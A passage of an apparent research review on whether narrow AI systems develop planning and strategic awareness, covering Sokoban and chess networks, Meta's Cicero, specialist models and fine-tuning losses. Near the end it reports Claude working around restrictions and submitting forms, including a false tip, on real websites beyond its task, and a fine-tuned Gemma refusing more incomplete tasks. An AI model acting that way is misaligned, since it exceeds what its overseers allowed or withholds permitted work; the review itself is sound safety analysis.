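Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning. The network is "model-free", meaning that, unlike MuZero, it has no built-in component for predicting the game. It also had no search results to imitate, so it is a better test than Leela of whether narrow training alone can produce planning.

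Bush and colleagues use a definition of planning close to Carlsmith's, so they looked for plans, signs that the agent evaluated them, and an effect of the plans on its play. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes predicted far better from the network's activity than from the board alone. Their predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, often before the agent had pushed anything.

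The researchers could also watch these routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, the agent first formed a short route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, its plans became more accurate. The agent began to benefit from such pauses at about the same point in training as it began to form plans.

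To test whether the plans controlled the agent's play, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They edited the network's activity to represent the squares on the short route as ones the agent would never use, and added activity pointing towards the long route. When they edited the third layer, the agent solved the level by the long route 98.8% of the time when the routes were for the agent itself and 80.6% when they were for a box. Random edits of similar size succeeded only 27.8% and 4.1% of the time, respectively.

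Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a probe could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy. The agent also sometimes walked in circles before making a push it couldn't undo, and its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. When the researchers retrained the agent with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, it spent more of this time standing still. Training had apparently taught it to delay while it improved its plan.

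### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the network's method from its weights rather than relying on probes alone. The network's memory consists of 96 "channels", each a grid of numbers shaped like the board. Fifty-nine of them are path channels, which hold candidate routes. For example, a high number at one square in a "right" channel means the agent will push a box to the right when the box reaches that square.

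The network builds its routes in four steps:

1. It starts short pieces of route next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Sets of weights called plan extension kernels lengthen each piece, one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so routes tend to turn only when they can't continue straight.
3. Walls and other obstacles add negative numbers. The same weights carry these back along the route and erase a stretch that leads nowhere, which lets an alternative emerge.
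4. If two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

Suppose a box can reach its target by going down then right, or right then down. Both routes appear in the network at first, but one soon disappears. When the researchers removed the weights that let the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The researchers found the same kind of mechanism in four other networks they had trained separately.

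The kernels contain information about how each push changes a box's position, so they are part of a predictive model of the game, even though the training method didn't include one. The network also ranks routes slightly differently from the reward it received in training. The reward included a small penalty for every step, but the numbers in the path channels don't measure a route's length. Shorter routes usually win because they connect box and target sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes.

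### Planning or rules of thumb

A sceptic could say that these networks have learned many rules of thumb that produce something like planning in familiar situations. Cruz's results are consistent with this view, since Leela handles different types of position differently, and Cruz can't rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

Results from unfamiliar positions also give sceptics some support. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a different network to imitate the moves of Stockfish, a leading chess program. On ordinary boards, it chose one of Stockfish's ten best moves 94% of the time. On boards with as many as 15 white knights, it still made a legal move 90% of the time but chose one of the top ten only 14% of the time. Some of this drop may be because White has so many winning moves on such boards that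 some fall outside the top ten, but the network's skill clearly didn't carry over as well as its grasp of the rules.

A system that fails in strange positions may still be planning. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes an opponent that won 56% of its games against the Go program KataGo by using formations that people handle easily. KataGo was running an explicit search during those games, so it was planning.

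Look-ahead may also not determine the final move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer ranked the right move first but the final layer chose another, usually safer, move. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found were still present in these puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues edited the network's activity to reduce its preference for safety, the network solved 71.7% of them.

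This makes look-ahead less reliable for predicting Leela's moves. But it is also evidence that the apparent look-ahead is distinct from the network's habits, because the two favoured different moves in these puzzles.

Limited depth is a fairer criticism of Leela than of the Sokoban network. Leela's network runs through its 15 layers once, while the Sokoban network repeats its calculation and can keep extending a route from one step to the next. But fifty steps in Sokoban aren't equivalent to fifty moves in chess, because a step covers only one square and there is no opponent.

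The Sokoban mechanism is the best evidence against the sceptical view. The researchers can trace in the weights how the network extends a route, detects an obstacle and switches to another route. When they strengthened the plan extension kernels by a factor of 1.4, the network solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. Memorised responses to familiar boards would not explain that. Each kernel is a simple rule, but so is each step of an ordinary search program, and Carlsmith's definition of planning doesn't require any particular algorithm.

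The Sokoban network may still not search in the usual sense. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found no sign that it scores several complete plans and picks the best, though they had low confidence in this. The later work found routes competing square by square, which is a looser kind of comparison than scoring complete plans.

It is also unclear how often other narrow training would produce planning. In both games, the rules are fixed, the player can see everything, and looking ahead is rewarded. The Sokoban network's memory also has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a small version of Pac-Man and in another type of network, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

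### What the plans are about

All these plans concern pieces, boxes and squares. None of the studies found a representation of the people who run the network, the computer it runs on, or what would happen if someone switched it off.

As with Othello-GPT, the training material is the better reason to think these networks had no strategic awareness. Leela's network learned from games that programs played against themselves, and the Sokoban network learned from levels that a program had generated. Planning further ahead wouldn't give them that awareness, because even a 5,000-step plan in Sokoban would only cover how to move boxes.

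These experiments support Carlsmith's view that planning can develop without anyone designing it, even in a narrow system, but they don't support the idea that strategic awareness will develop along with planning.

### Planning around other people

Cicero, a system that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, is an intermediate case because its plans included people. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory. They negotiate in private and then all move at once, and their promises aren't binding. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) entered Cicero anonymously in 40 online games, as reported in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents.

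Meta's researchers designed Cicero's planner themselves, so it isn't an example of planning that emerged from training. It shows what a narrow planner may need to represent when its task depends on other people. The planner predicts what each player *i* will do by looking for the strategy π*ᵢ* that maximises

*uᵢ*(π*ᵢ*, π₋*ᵢ*) − λ *D*(π*ᵢ* ‖ τ*ᵢ*).

Here *uᵢ* is the player's expected result, given the other players' strategies π₋*ᵢ*. The strategy τ*ᵢ* is what a model trained on human games predicts from the board and the conversation so far, *D* measures how far π*ᵢ* departs from it, and λ sets how much weight that departure gets. If England promises to retreat, τ*ᵢ* shifts towards a retreat, but the planner also calculates whether England would gain by breaking its word.

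Cicero also accounted for what each player knew. If it had arranged an attack with an ally, it predicted the victim's moves by assuming the victim hadn't seen their messages. Before sending a message, it checked whether the message would harm its position, for example by giving away an attack.

Cicero planned with a model of other players' aims and knowledge, and of who controlled which territory, but only within the game. The planner considered how conversations would affect the current turn, not how they would affect relationships over a whole game.

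The language model that wrote Cicero's messages had broader knowledge, because its developers had pretrained it on internet text before training it further on 40,408 Diplomacy games with dialogue. However, the planner and the language model exchanged very little information. The planner gave the language model intended moves to write about, and other players' messages influenced the planner through predictions of their moves. This design kept most of the language model's broad knowledge out of Cicero's plans. A developer who used a single general language model for both planning and writing messages would lose that separation.

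Playing well with people was also hard without human data. In a version of Diplomacy without dialogue, an earlier program trained only by self-play did poorly in games with several people because it didn't follow the norms they expected of an ally. A system specialized in negotiation has to learn how people behave, whereas self-play is enough for chess because the players have nothing to gain from cooperating.

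## Whether strong specialists can be trained on narrow data alone

Researchers trained the chess and Sokoban networks only on positions and puzzles, which is the main reason to think they contain nothing about people or off switches. The same reasoning would apply to more useful specialists if developers could build them from narrow data too. But *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) notes that developers currently make most specialists by fine-tuning a general model, with some notable exceptions.

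### How many models build on another model

The best public records come from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,669,509 public models there on 28 February 2026. Developers who start from an existing model can name that "parent" in a tag. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that fewer than 30% of models named a parent in an earlier period, when the site had more than 1.5 million models.

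The true share is probably higher, because a missing tag doesn't show that the developer started from scratch. Counting models also gives an abandoned experiment the same weight as a popular system. Wu and colleagues had 967,002 models left after excluding recent and very small ones, and only 66,909 of those had at least two likes.

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, avoided both problems by paying trained annotators to check the most popular models by hand. Their sample of 2,875 models accounts for about half of all downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. The annotators recorded a model as derived only if it reused another model's weights, not just its design. Fine-tuned models received 21% of downloads. Models with "continued pretraining", meaning more training of the same kind as the first stage, usually on new data, received 16%. Quantized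 models, copies with less precise weights that run on cheaper hardware, received 4%.

Many derived models aren't specialists. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, drew family trees for 1.86 million models. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 language model contains 146 descendants over five generations, but only five of the model's 18 direct children are fine-tuned, and the rest are quantized copies. Laufer and colleagues also found that large base models tend to list many languages, while their descendants list one or a few. These lists show what developers advertise, so a model labelled "English" may still be able to read French.

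These studies show that reusing another model's weights is very common, but none measured what share of specialists developers build from general models. Their figures include chatbots made from general models and leave out private systems, so the evidence on specialists has to come from individual fields.

### Fields that still train on their own data

Predicting protein structure is the most successful example of narrow training outside games. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the chain. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) summarises how DeepMind trained it. DeepMind mainly used tens of thousands of structures that scientists had worked out by experiment and stored in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. It also used large databases of protein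 sequences and AlphaFold's own predictions for about 350,000 groups of sequences.

Later developers have relied even more on predicted structures. *SimpleFold* (2025) describes a system trained on roughly 2 million structures, about 160,000 of them experimental and the rest predicted. *SeedFold* (2025) describes one trained on 26.5 million structures, of which only 180,000 are experimental. Its developers produced most of the others with AlphaFold 2's weights. An earlier specialist can therefore supply much of the training data for a later one, without any general model.

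The research organisation Biohub (2026) trained a model called ESMC on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. Biohub calls ESMC a language model and the release that includes it a "world model of protein biology". Both terms could mislead someone worried about strategic awareness, because "language" here means amino acids and "world" means proteins.

Similarly, GraphCast, a weather forecasting model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from 39 years of reconstructed weather data. Board-game programs can learn without any outside data by playing against themselves.

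In July 2026 DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project* (Moon, 2026) linked the decision to Google's focus on Gemini, its general model. *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (Randolph) reported that AlphaFold had largely accomplished its task and that outside researchers were already continuing the work, so the breakup was not necessarily a defeat for specialised systems. Such systems also kept improving. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company, announced a system more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of how proteins bind to other molecules.

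General models are starting to enter this field too. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a large language model whose developers taught it to fold proteins while still training it on ordinary language. It can also answer questions about a protein, such as how far apart two of its amino acids are. Training rewards answers that match the shape the model predicted for the protein, so it can't earn the reward by recalling a fact. A developer might prefer a model like this even if it folded proteins no better than a specialist, because scientists could ask it questions.

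### Robots and cars

Robot developers more often start from a general model. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review of systems that turn images and instructions into movements, describes building on a vision-language model as common practice. Developers usually pretrain vision-language models, which take both images and text, on web data.

*Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much general pretraining helps a network learn to control simulated robots. One version of the network started from scratch and the other from Qwen3-VL-4B, a general vision-language model. Both received the same robot training.

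| Simulated tasks | Success from scratch | Success from the general model |
|---|---|---|
| One arm at a table, long tasks | 66.6% | 92.4% |
| One arm, scenes that mimic a real robot's | 19.4% | 45.8% |
| Humanoid robot in household scenes | 20.3% | 49.5% |

When Lin and colleagues gave the network a more powerful component for producing movements, the general starting point was still more than 21 percentage points better on every set of tasks.

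This comparison is somewhat unfair to narrow training. A network designed for billions of web examples had to learn from robot data alone how to see, read instructions and move. A design made for small datasets might do better. *VLA-0* (2025) cites Diffusion Policy, a method that trains from scratch on task data and performs well at a range of object-handling tasks.

A robot also doesn't seem to need most of what its base model has learned. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared many vision-language models as starting points for simulated robots. Starting from any of these models beat training from scratch, but a model's general ability poorly predicted how well the robot performed. The part that processes images limited performance more than the part that processes language. Lin and colleagues found that extra training on planning and reasoning questions raised success on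 the long table tasks from 92.4% to 95.2%, but cut it on the second set from 45.8% to 37.8%.

Self-driving cars have changed since 2021, when Carlsmith judged their models of the world too narrow for strategic awareness. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a broader system with three main parts:

- A sensor encoder combines input from cameras, lidar and radar, for fast reactions.
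- A vision-language model interprets unusual scenes. Waymo trained it using Gemini, to draw on Gemini's knowledge of the world, and fine-tuned it on driving data.
- A decoder takes the output of both, predicts what other road users will do and generates a path for the car.

Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on a road with a clear lane beside it. The sensors might detect enough space to pass, but the vision-language model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route. The full system is too large to run in a car, so Waymo distils it into smaller models, and a separate layer checks the paths they produce. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), slides by the company's head of machine-learning infrastructure, shows the same three parts.

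Carlsmith's description therefore no longer fits Waymo's cars, because general knowledge can now influence where they go. His conclusion may still be right. Avoiding a fire requires some knowledge of fires but no knowledge of what control over people would bring, and nothing in Waymo's account suggests that the cars use the latter to plan. But the conclusion now depends on which knowledge the planner uses and how much of it reaches the smaller models in the car.

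### A task that networks learned only with easier examples

Michaud and colleagues show one way broader training can help with a narrow task. Their experiment uses strings of bits, which are zeros and ones. The parity of a group of bits is 1 if the group contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise.

Each string begins with control bits that indicate which sub-tasks to solve, and the remaining bits are task bits. Each sub-task has its own fixed group of task bits, and its answer is the parity of that group. When several sub-tasks are active, the answer is the parity of all their groups combined. The network must learn from examples which bits matter.

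Suppose the task bits are 1 0 1 1 0 1. Sub-task A uses the first and fourth bits, and sub-task B uses the second and sixth.

- With only A switched on, the relevant bits are 1 and 1, so the answer is 0.
- With only B switched on, they are 0 and 1, so the answer is 1.
- With both switched on, they are 1, 1, 0 and 1, so the answer is 1.

The combined answer is also the parity of the two separate answers, 0 and 1, so a network that has learned A and B needs to learn little more to compute it.

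The main experiment used 64 task bits and four sub-tasks of four bits each. The hard task combined all four sub-tasks, so its answer depended on 16 bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mix of the hard task and the four separate sub-tasks, so only a fifth of the examples came from the hard task. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of these networks learned the hard task, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. Another 40 networks trained on the hard task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples.

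Parity is hard to learn because a network that has found 15 of the 16 relevant bits, but ignores the last one, still does no better than chance. Training therefore gives it almost no sign that it is close. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. The separate sub-tasks let the network find four groups of four bits first, and then the hard task only requires the parity of four answers.

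Deeper networks benefited more, which fits this explanation. With two layers between input and output, a network can work out the four answers in the first layer and combine them in the second. Only 19 of 40 networks with one layer between input and output learned the hard task, and they learned it much more slowly. But the one-layer networks still did better than networks trained on the hard task alone, so combining answers from one layer to the next can't be the whole explanation.

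Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and don't know whether real tasks show equally strong effects. They also point out that in many fields, developers can train good specialists on domain data alone. For example, they say self-driving cars don't need broad text data. This is consistent with Waymo's use of Gemini, since a car may benefit from general knowledge without needing it for ordinary driving.

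The "broad" data in this experiment were also much narrower than the internet, since all of them concerned parts of the hard task. The result supports including easier, related material in a specialist's training, but not including everything people have written. A chemistry model might need arithmetic and basic physics before it could learn advanced chemistry, but it would probably not need to learn about company takeovers or AI laboratories. However, developers may not know which easier skills a difficult task depends on, and training on almost everything saves them from having to find out.

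### Specialists against general models

BloombergGPT, a financial language model with 50 billion weights, was an early attempt to train a specialist from scratch. According to *Survey of Specialized Large Language Model* (2025), it set new records at recognising names in financial text and judging whether the text was positive or negative. But Bloomberg trained it on almost as much general text as financial text, so it didn't learn from narrow data alone. The medical models in the same survey, such as PMC-LLaMA and ChatDoctor, are fine-tuned versions of Meta's general model LLaMA.

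The advantage of pretraining on text from one field has since shrunk, at least in political science. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) compares ConfliBERT, a model pretrained for research on political conflict, with ModernBERT, a general one. When researchers built ConfliBERT, the best general alternative had been trained on about 3.3 billion tokens. ModernBERT was trained on 2 trillion, about 600 times as many, and that much web text includes a lot about wars and protests. The paper suggests that political scientists fine-tune the latest general model instead of building a new specialist every few years. According to the paper, though, general models will probably remain inadequate for some tasks.

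Further training on data from a field can still improve a general model a great deal. *FrontierMat* (2026) tests language models on difficult problems in materials research. Training in the field raised the score of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a general model whose weights are public, from 36.7% to 55.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7%, too close to show which model is better. *FlowerTune* (2025) found that in medicine and coding, models with earlier training in the field did better after fine-tuning than general models did. These specialists all began as general models, so their results are little evidence of what narrow data alone can achieve.

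A fair test would compare two models of the same size, one trained only on the field's data and the other pretrained on general text and then fine-tuned on the same data. Such comparisons are rare. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a small language model trained only on 60,000 artificial examples about analysing rotating shafts. It argues for specialised models, but it includes no comparison with a fine-tuned general model and describes the question as open. The robot experiments by Lin and colleagues come close to a fair test, and in them starting from a general model clearly worked better. When Michaud and colleagues tried to make a specialist in Python code with limited data, a pruned general model also outperformed one trained from scratch.

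Michaud and colleagues connect the question to an unresolved one about how general models work. If their ability consists of many separate skills, a specialist could in principle match them in its domain with only the skills it needs there. If their ability comes from one unified method of thinking, such a specialist may be difficult to build.

### What separates the two groups of fields

Plentiful data, clear scoring and a closed domain all make narrow training easier. Go has all three, since a program can generate as many games as training requires, the rules determine who won, and nothing outside the board affects the result. Cases with only some of these advantages suggest that a closed domain matters most.

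AlphaFold had only tens of thousands of experimental structures to learn from, far fewer examples than a language model needs. This was enough because all proteins use the same small set of building blocks and obey the same physics, and scientists can check a predicted shape against a measured one. By contrast, Waymo still used Gemini to help with rare events in December 2025, even though its cars had driven well over 100 million miles by themselves and it could simulate many more. Almost anything can turn up on a road, and even a vast driving record may contain few examples of rare events such as a vehicle on fire.

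Clear scoring isn't enough to train a strong coding assistant on code alone. Developers have huge amounts of code and can often check a program by running it, but customers describe what they want in ordinary language, and the program might be for a hospital, a bank or a video game. The assistant needs some understanding of all of these, which a general model already has.

General models are also a convenient starting point in any field. Michaud and colleagues note that a company can use the same base model for many products. A customer can fine-tune a free one without collecting enough data to train a model from scratch. So the fact that developers build most specialists from general models is weak evidence that they have to.

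This division matters for strategic awareness because most of the closed fields don't involve people. A protein model trained on protein data has little chance to learn about money, companies or its own off switch. Systems that advise managers, negotiate or write software have to deal with what people want, and developers have the most reason to build these systems from general models. Narrow data therefore offer the most protection in fields where a system would have little use for strategic awareness anyway.

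## What narrow fine-tuning leaves of a general model

How narrow a general model becomes when it is fine-tuned into a specialist depends on what the fine-tuning removes. Ordinary fine-tuning, unlike pruning or unlearning, isn't meant to remove anything, because its objective measures only how well the model does on the chosen examples.

In the simplest version, each training step changes a weight *w* to

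*w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*.

The loss *L* measures how far the model's outputs are from the examples, and the learning rate *η* sets the size of each step. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and usually takes small steps, so most weights change little.

Many developers leave the original weights alone and train a small addition called a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. If *W* is one of the model's tables of weights and *x* is the activity that enters it, the output becomes

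*Wx* + *s* *BAx*,

where *A* and *B* are two much narrower tables and *s* sets the strength of the addition. The rank is the number of rows in *A*, which is also the number of columns in *B*. A square table with 2,560 rows holds about 6.6 million weights. An adapter of rank 32 for that table holds about 164,000, or 2.5% as many. Taking the adapter off restores the original model exactly, so anyone who has both parts also has the general model.

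### Kept, hidden or lost

After fine-tuning, a model may still show a skill it had before. It may instead have stopped showing the skill but kept most of what the skill depends on, so that a different prompt or a little retraining brings it back. Or it may have lost the skill and have to relearn it from scratch. An ordinary test can't tell a hidden skill from a lost one, because the model fails either way.

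In 2023 and 2024, some researchers came to see fine-tuning as a shallow change that left a model's abilities largely intact. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 result of this kind, in which a different prompt restored abilities that a model seemed to have lost.

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes a more direct test. A model seemed to forget its first task while learning a second. The researchers briefly retrained it on half of the first task's data and tested it on the other half. It scored nearly 100% when they did this early in the second task, and 96% when they did it at the end. If the model had lost the knowledge, retraining it on one half of the facts would not have brought back the other half.

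Palit and colleagues found both hidden and lost knowledge in one experiment. They trained a model on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B, then fine-tuned it only on new people whose facts overlapped with group B's. Recall of group A's facts soon collapsed, then partly returned without further training on group A, and then slowly and permanently declined.

Suppose all the new people live in towns from group B's list. The quickest way for training to reduce the errors is to make those towns more likely answers for everyone, which hides where the people in group A live. In a simplified model of this process, the internal state *h* for an old fact changes at the rate

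d*h*/d*t* ≈ −*α* *δ*,

where *δ* is the average error signal from the new facts and *α* is how much structure all the facts share. Every old fact moves in the same direction, so the differences between them survive. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shared movement gets in the way and training reverses it. Smaller changes to individual facts keep building up, however, and cause the lasting loss. When the new people's facts overlapped with both groups, recall of both simply declined slowly.

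Palit and colleagues restored a pretrained language model's recall of old facts by removing a single direction from each weight update. That supports the thin-layer view, but the slow decline shows that the view has a limit. Both sets of experiments tested recall of facts, and fine-tuning may affect a skill such as planning differently.

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Insight to Action*, identified a pattern of activity in the small model Gemma-2-2B that helps it solve maths problems. Fine-tuning on maths strengthened this pattern even when they chose the training problems at random, and the versions with the strongest pattern scored highest. So fine-tuning can improve a skill partly by strengthening something the base model already has, at least for this one pattern.

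### Two specialists with very different losses

Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, fine-tuned language models to mark names in text, such as those of people, places and organisations. They then gave two of the models, LLaMA3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, five general tests. On general knowledge, maths word problems, common sense and truthfulness, the fine-tuned models scored between 4.33 percentage points lower and 3.04 points higher than the originals.

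On the fifth test, which measures reading comprehension, the scores rose by 25.5 and 45.3 points. Zhan and colleagues suggest that practice at finding names helped, because many of the answers are names. The models may also have learned to reply with a few words from the passage, which is the kind of answer that scores well on this test. In that case, some of the improvement reflects an ability the models had before fine-tuning.

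Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning*, got a much worse result for general ability. They taught two models to write plans for using 23 software tools that help run industrial equipment. Each plan lists the tools to call, their order and their inputs. Without any description of the tools, the fine-tuned models chose tools better than the original Gemma model did with full descriptions.

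After fine-tuning, Gemma 4 E4B fell from 84% to 67% on 100 general multiple-choice questions, and Qwen3-4B fell from 75% to 46%. Gemma lost 21 correct answers and gained four, a split very unlikely to arise by chance. Shemla and colleagues didn't test whether retraining would restore the lost answers. The models may still have been able to answer some of those questions in another format, since they had been trained to write plans in a fixed format and the test required brief reasoning and a choice of letter.

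| | Marking names | Planning tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | More than 7,000 | About 1,740 |
| Adapter rank | 256 | 32 |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.0002 |
| Change in general scores | −4.33 to +3.04 points on four tests | −17 and −29 points on 100 questions |

### What may account for the difference

The learning rate is the most obvious candidate, because it was ten times higher in the tool study. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) varied it while keeping the task and the amount of training the same. ("Self-preservation" here means keeping old skills while learning new ones, not a model protecting itself.) They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,024 examples of judging whether a Chinese text supports, opposes or is neutral towards something. They then tested it on science questions, pronoun puzzles, everyday physics and arithmetic. The figures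 are averages over two runs.

| Learning rate | Change on the new task (points) | Average change on the four other tests (points) | Earlier correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | +12.0 | −0.1 | 97% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁷ | +3.3 | −0.7 | 95% |
| 10⁻⁶ | +10.5 | −2.0 | 90% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | +9.7 | −3.0 | 82% |
| 10⁻⁵ | −2.1 | −28.0 | 33% |

At the highest rate, the model also got worse at the new task, so the 33% comes from a model that failed as a specialist. The versions that learned something useful kept between 82% and 97% of their earlier correct answers, but averages can hide a large loss in one area. At the second-highest rate, the largest drop among the four tests was almost 20 points.

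Averages can also hide changes within a single test. In another experiment, Cho and colleagues found that 3.56% of answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so accuracy rose by only 0.05 percentage points. The name-marking models, whose scores barely changed, may also have gained some correct answers and lost others.

These learning rates aren't directly comparable with those in the two adapter studies, because Cho and colleagues trained all the weights. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), simply lowering the rate reduced forgetting but also left the model weaker at the new task.

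The same paper shows that the task matters because the forgetting in one training step is at most proportional to *η*√*L*. This limit doubles when the task's loss is four times as high. The model's initial loss is probably higher on a plan full of unfamiliar tool names than on a sentence with its names marked, which still looks much like ordinary text. Qwen3 began the tool training with a higher loss than Gemma and also forgot more, as one would expect if the loss matters.

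Adapter size alone can't explain the gap between the two studies, because the models that forgot less had the larger adapters. Other things being equal, though, a smaller adapter seems to reduce forgetting somewhat. Gemma scored 69% on the general questions with an adapter of rank 8 and 67% with one of rank 32. Qwen3's adapter was also larger relative to the model, at 1.62% of its weights compared with 0.63% for Gemma. Shemla and colleagues think this probably contributed to Qwen3's larger loss, but they warn that the models differ in other ways and that most of their results come from single runs.

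The base model may also affect how much is forgotten. The name-marking models were larger than Qwen3-4B, and *HyperRepair* (2026) cites evidence that longer pretraining can make a model more sensitive to changes in its weights. But it is hard to predict which models will forget most. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen models were generally more stable than Llama and Gemma models, the reverse of the tool study's result.

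### Losses across a wider range of abilities

Thede and colleagues fine-tuned seven models with up to 80 billion weights on legal or medical data mixed with general data. They measured changes as percentages of the original scores. After training on example answers to legal questions, scores for factual knowledge and related skills fell by 4.3% in Llama models and 11.3% in Gemma models, while Qwen models stayed stable. Llama's reasoning score fell by 8.2% and its multilingual score by 29.4%.

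Some of the largest changes were in the models' default behavior. Gemma became 54.9% less likely to attempt tasks with incomplete instructions, refusing more of them instead. Its answers also became much shorter. Training the models to prefer better answers over worse ones caused less forgetting than training them to imitate examples. Preference training also recovered some of the losses when it came after imitation training, so not all of the lost performance reflected lost ability.

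Thede and colleagues repeated the training with the same amount of general-purpose data and found no consistent reduction in forgetting, so the narrow data were not clearly the cause. A specialist may therefore lose abilities because further training disturbed its weights, rather than because its new task doesn't require them. This differs from Drexler's picture, in which optimisation removes unneeded skills, and it won't necessarily remove the dangerous ones.

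Losses can nevertheless be severe. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that general abilities fell by an average of 33.2 points across its fine-tuned models. One of them, a version of Qwen3-8B specialised in nutrition, acknowledged that a query wasn't about food only 10.7% of the time, down from 99.6% before fine-tuning. This kind of narrowness is hardly safer, since the model had become worse at recognising queries outside its specialty.

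Developers can also keep general abilities on purpose. When Cho and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3-4B on the Chinese-language task alone, its average score on the four other tests fell by 4.3 points. When they mixed in examples from four further tasks, the average rose by 0.9 points, although none of those examples came from the tests. The model improved about equally at the Chinese-language task both times. A company whose specialized model has to talk to customers has good reason to train it this way.

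### Whether planning survives

Giving a general model a bounded task doesn't limit the means it uses. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude worked around restrictions or submitted forms on real websites when it should not have. In one case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude's task was only to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. Claude is a general model, but a specialist that keeps the same abilities could go beyond its task in similar ways.

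It is harder to say whether specialized models keep the ability to plan, because most studies of forgetting have measured other abilities. Thede and colleagues compare 13 earlier studies, of which nine tested factual knowledge and three tested reasoning. None tested using software tools or keeping track of commitments over several turns of a conversation, and the comparison has no category for planning.

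Thede and colleagues tested two neglected abilities, tool use and keeping track of commitments. Performance on tool use was mostly stable, though it fell by 7.2% in Llama models trained to imitate examples. Performance on keeping track of commitments fell by 16.6% in Llama and 10.2% in Gemma. An agent needs both abilities to carry out a long plan, but a model can do well on such tests without planning in Carlsmith's sense.

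The tool-planning models' success doesn't show what happened to any planning ability they had before fine-tuning either, because they were fine-tuned to write plans. Shemla and colleagues also mostly scored the written plans, and a model can write a plan without doing any planning, as in Carlsmith's business plan example.

The evidence that fine-tuned models keep strategic awareness is therefore much better for their knowledge of the world than for their ability to plan with it. Facts about money, companies and computers are the kind of knowledge researchers have tested most, and models keep much of it after moderate fine-tuning. A specialist made from a general model can probably still answer Carlsmith's two test questions, but none of these experiments measured whether it can still use the answers to plan.

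## Whether a specialised model knows its own situation

A model can know a great deal about AI without applying any of it to itself. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes early tests of situational awareness in which researchers asked models about their own architecture and training, with inconclusive results. A much larger test, the Situational Awareness Dataset, followed in 2024. According to *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), it requires models to state facts about themselves, recognise text they wrote, work out where someone is using them and follow instructions that depend on self-knowledge. Researchers have since studied some of these abilities separately, and models are much better at some than at others.

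### Knowing that it is an AI

Training on text about AI doesn't by itself teach a model to call itself an AI. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traces first-person statements about being an AI through the training of two families of small language models, Pythia and OLMo 2. Pythia learned from text collected before chatbot conversations were common. A Pythia base model wrote 42,500 passages in response to prompts about having an inner life. Only 62 contained such a statement, and all 62 were accidental.

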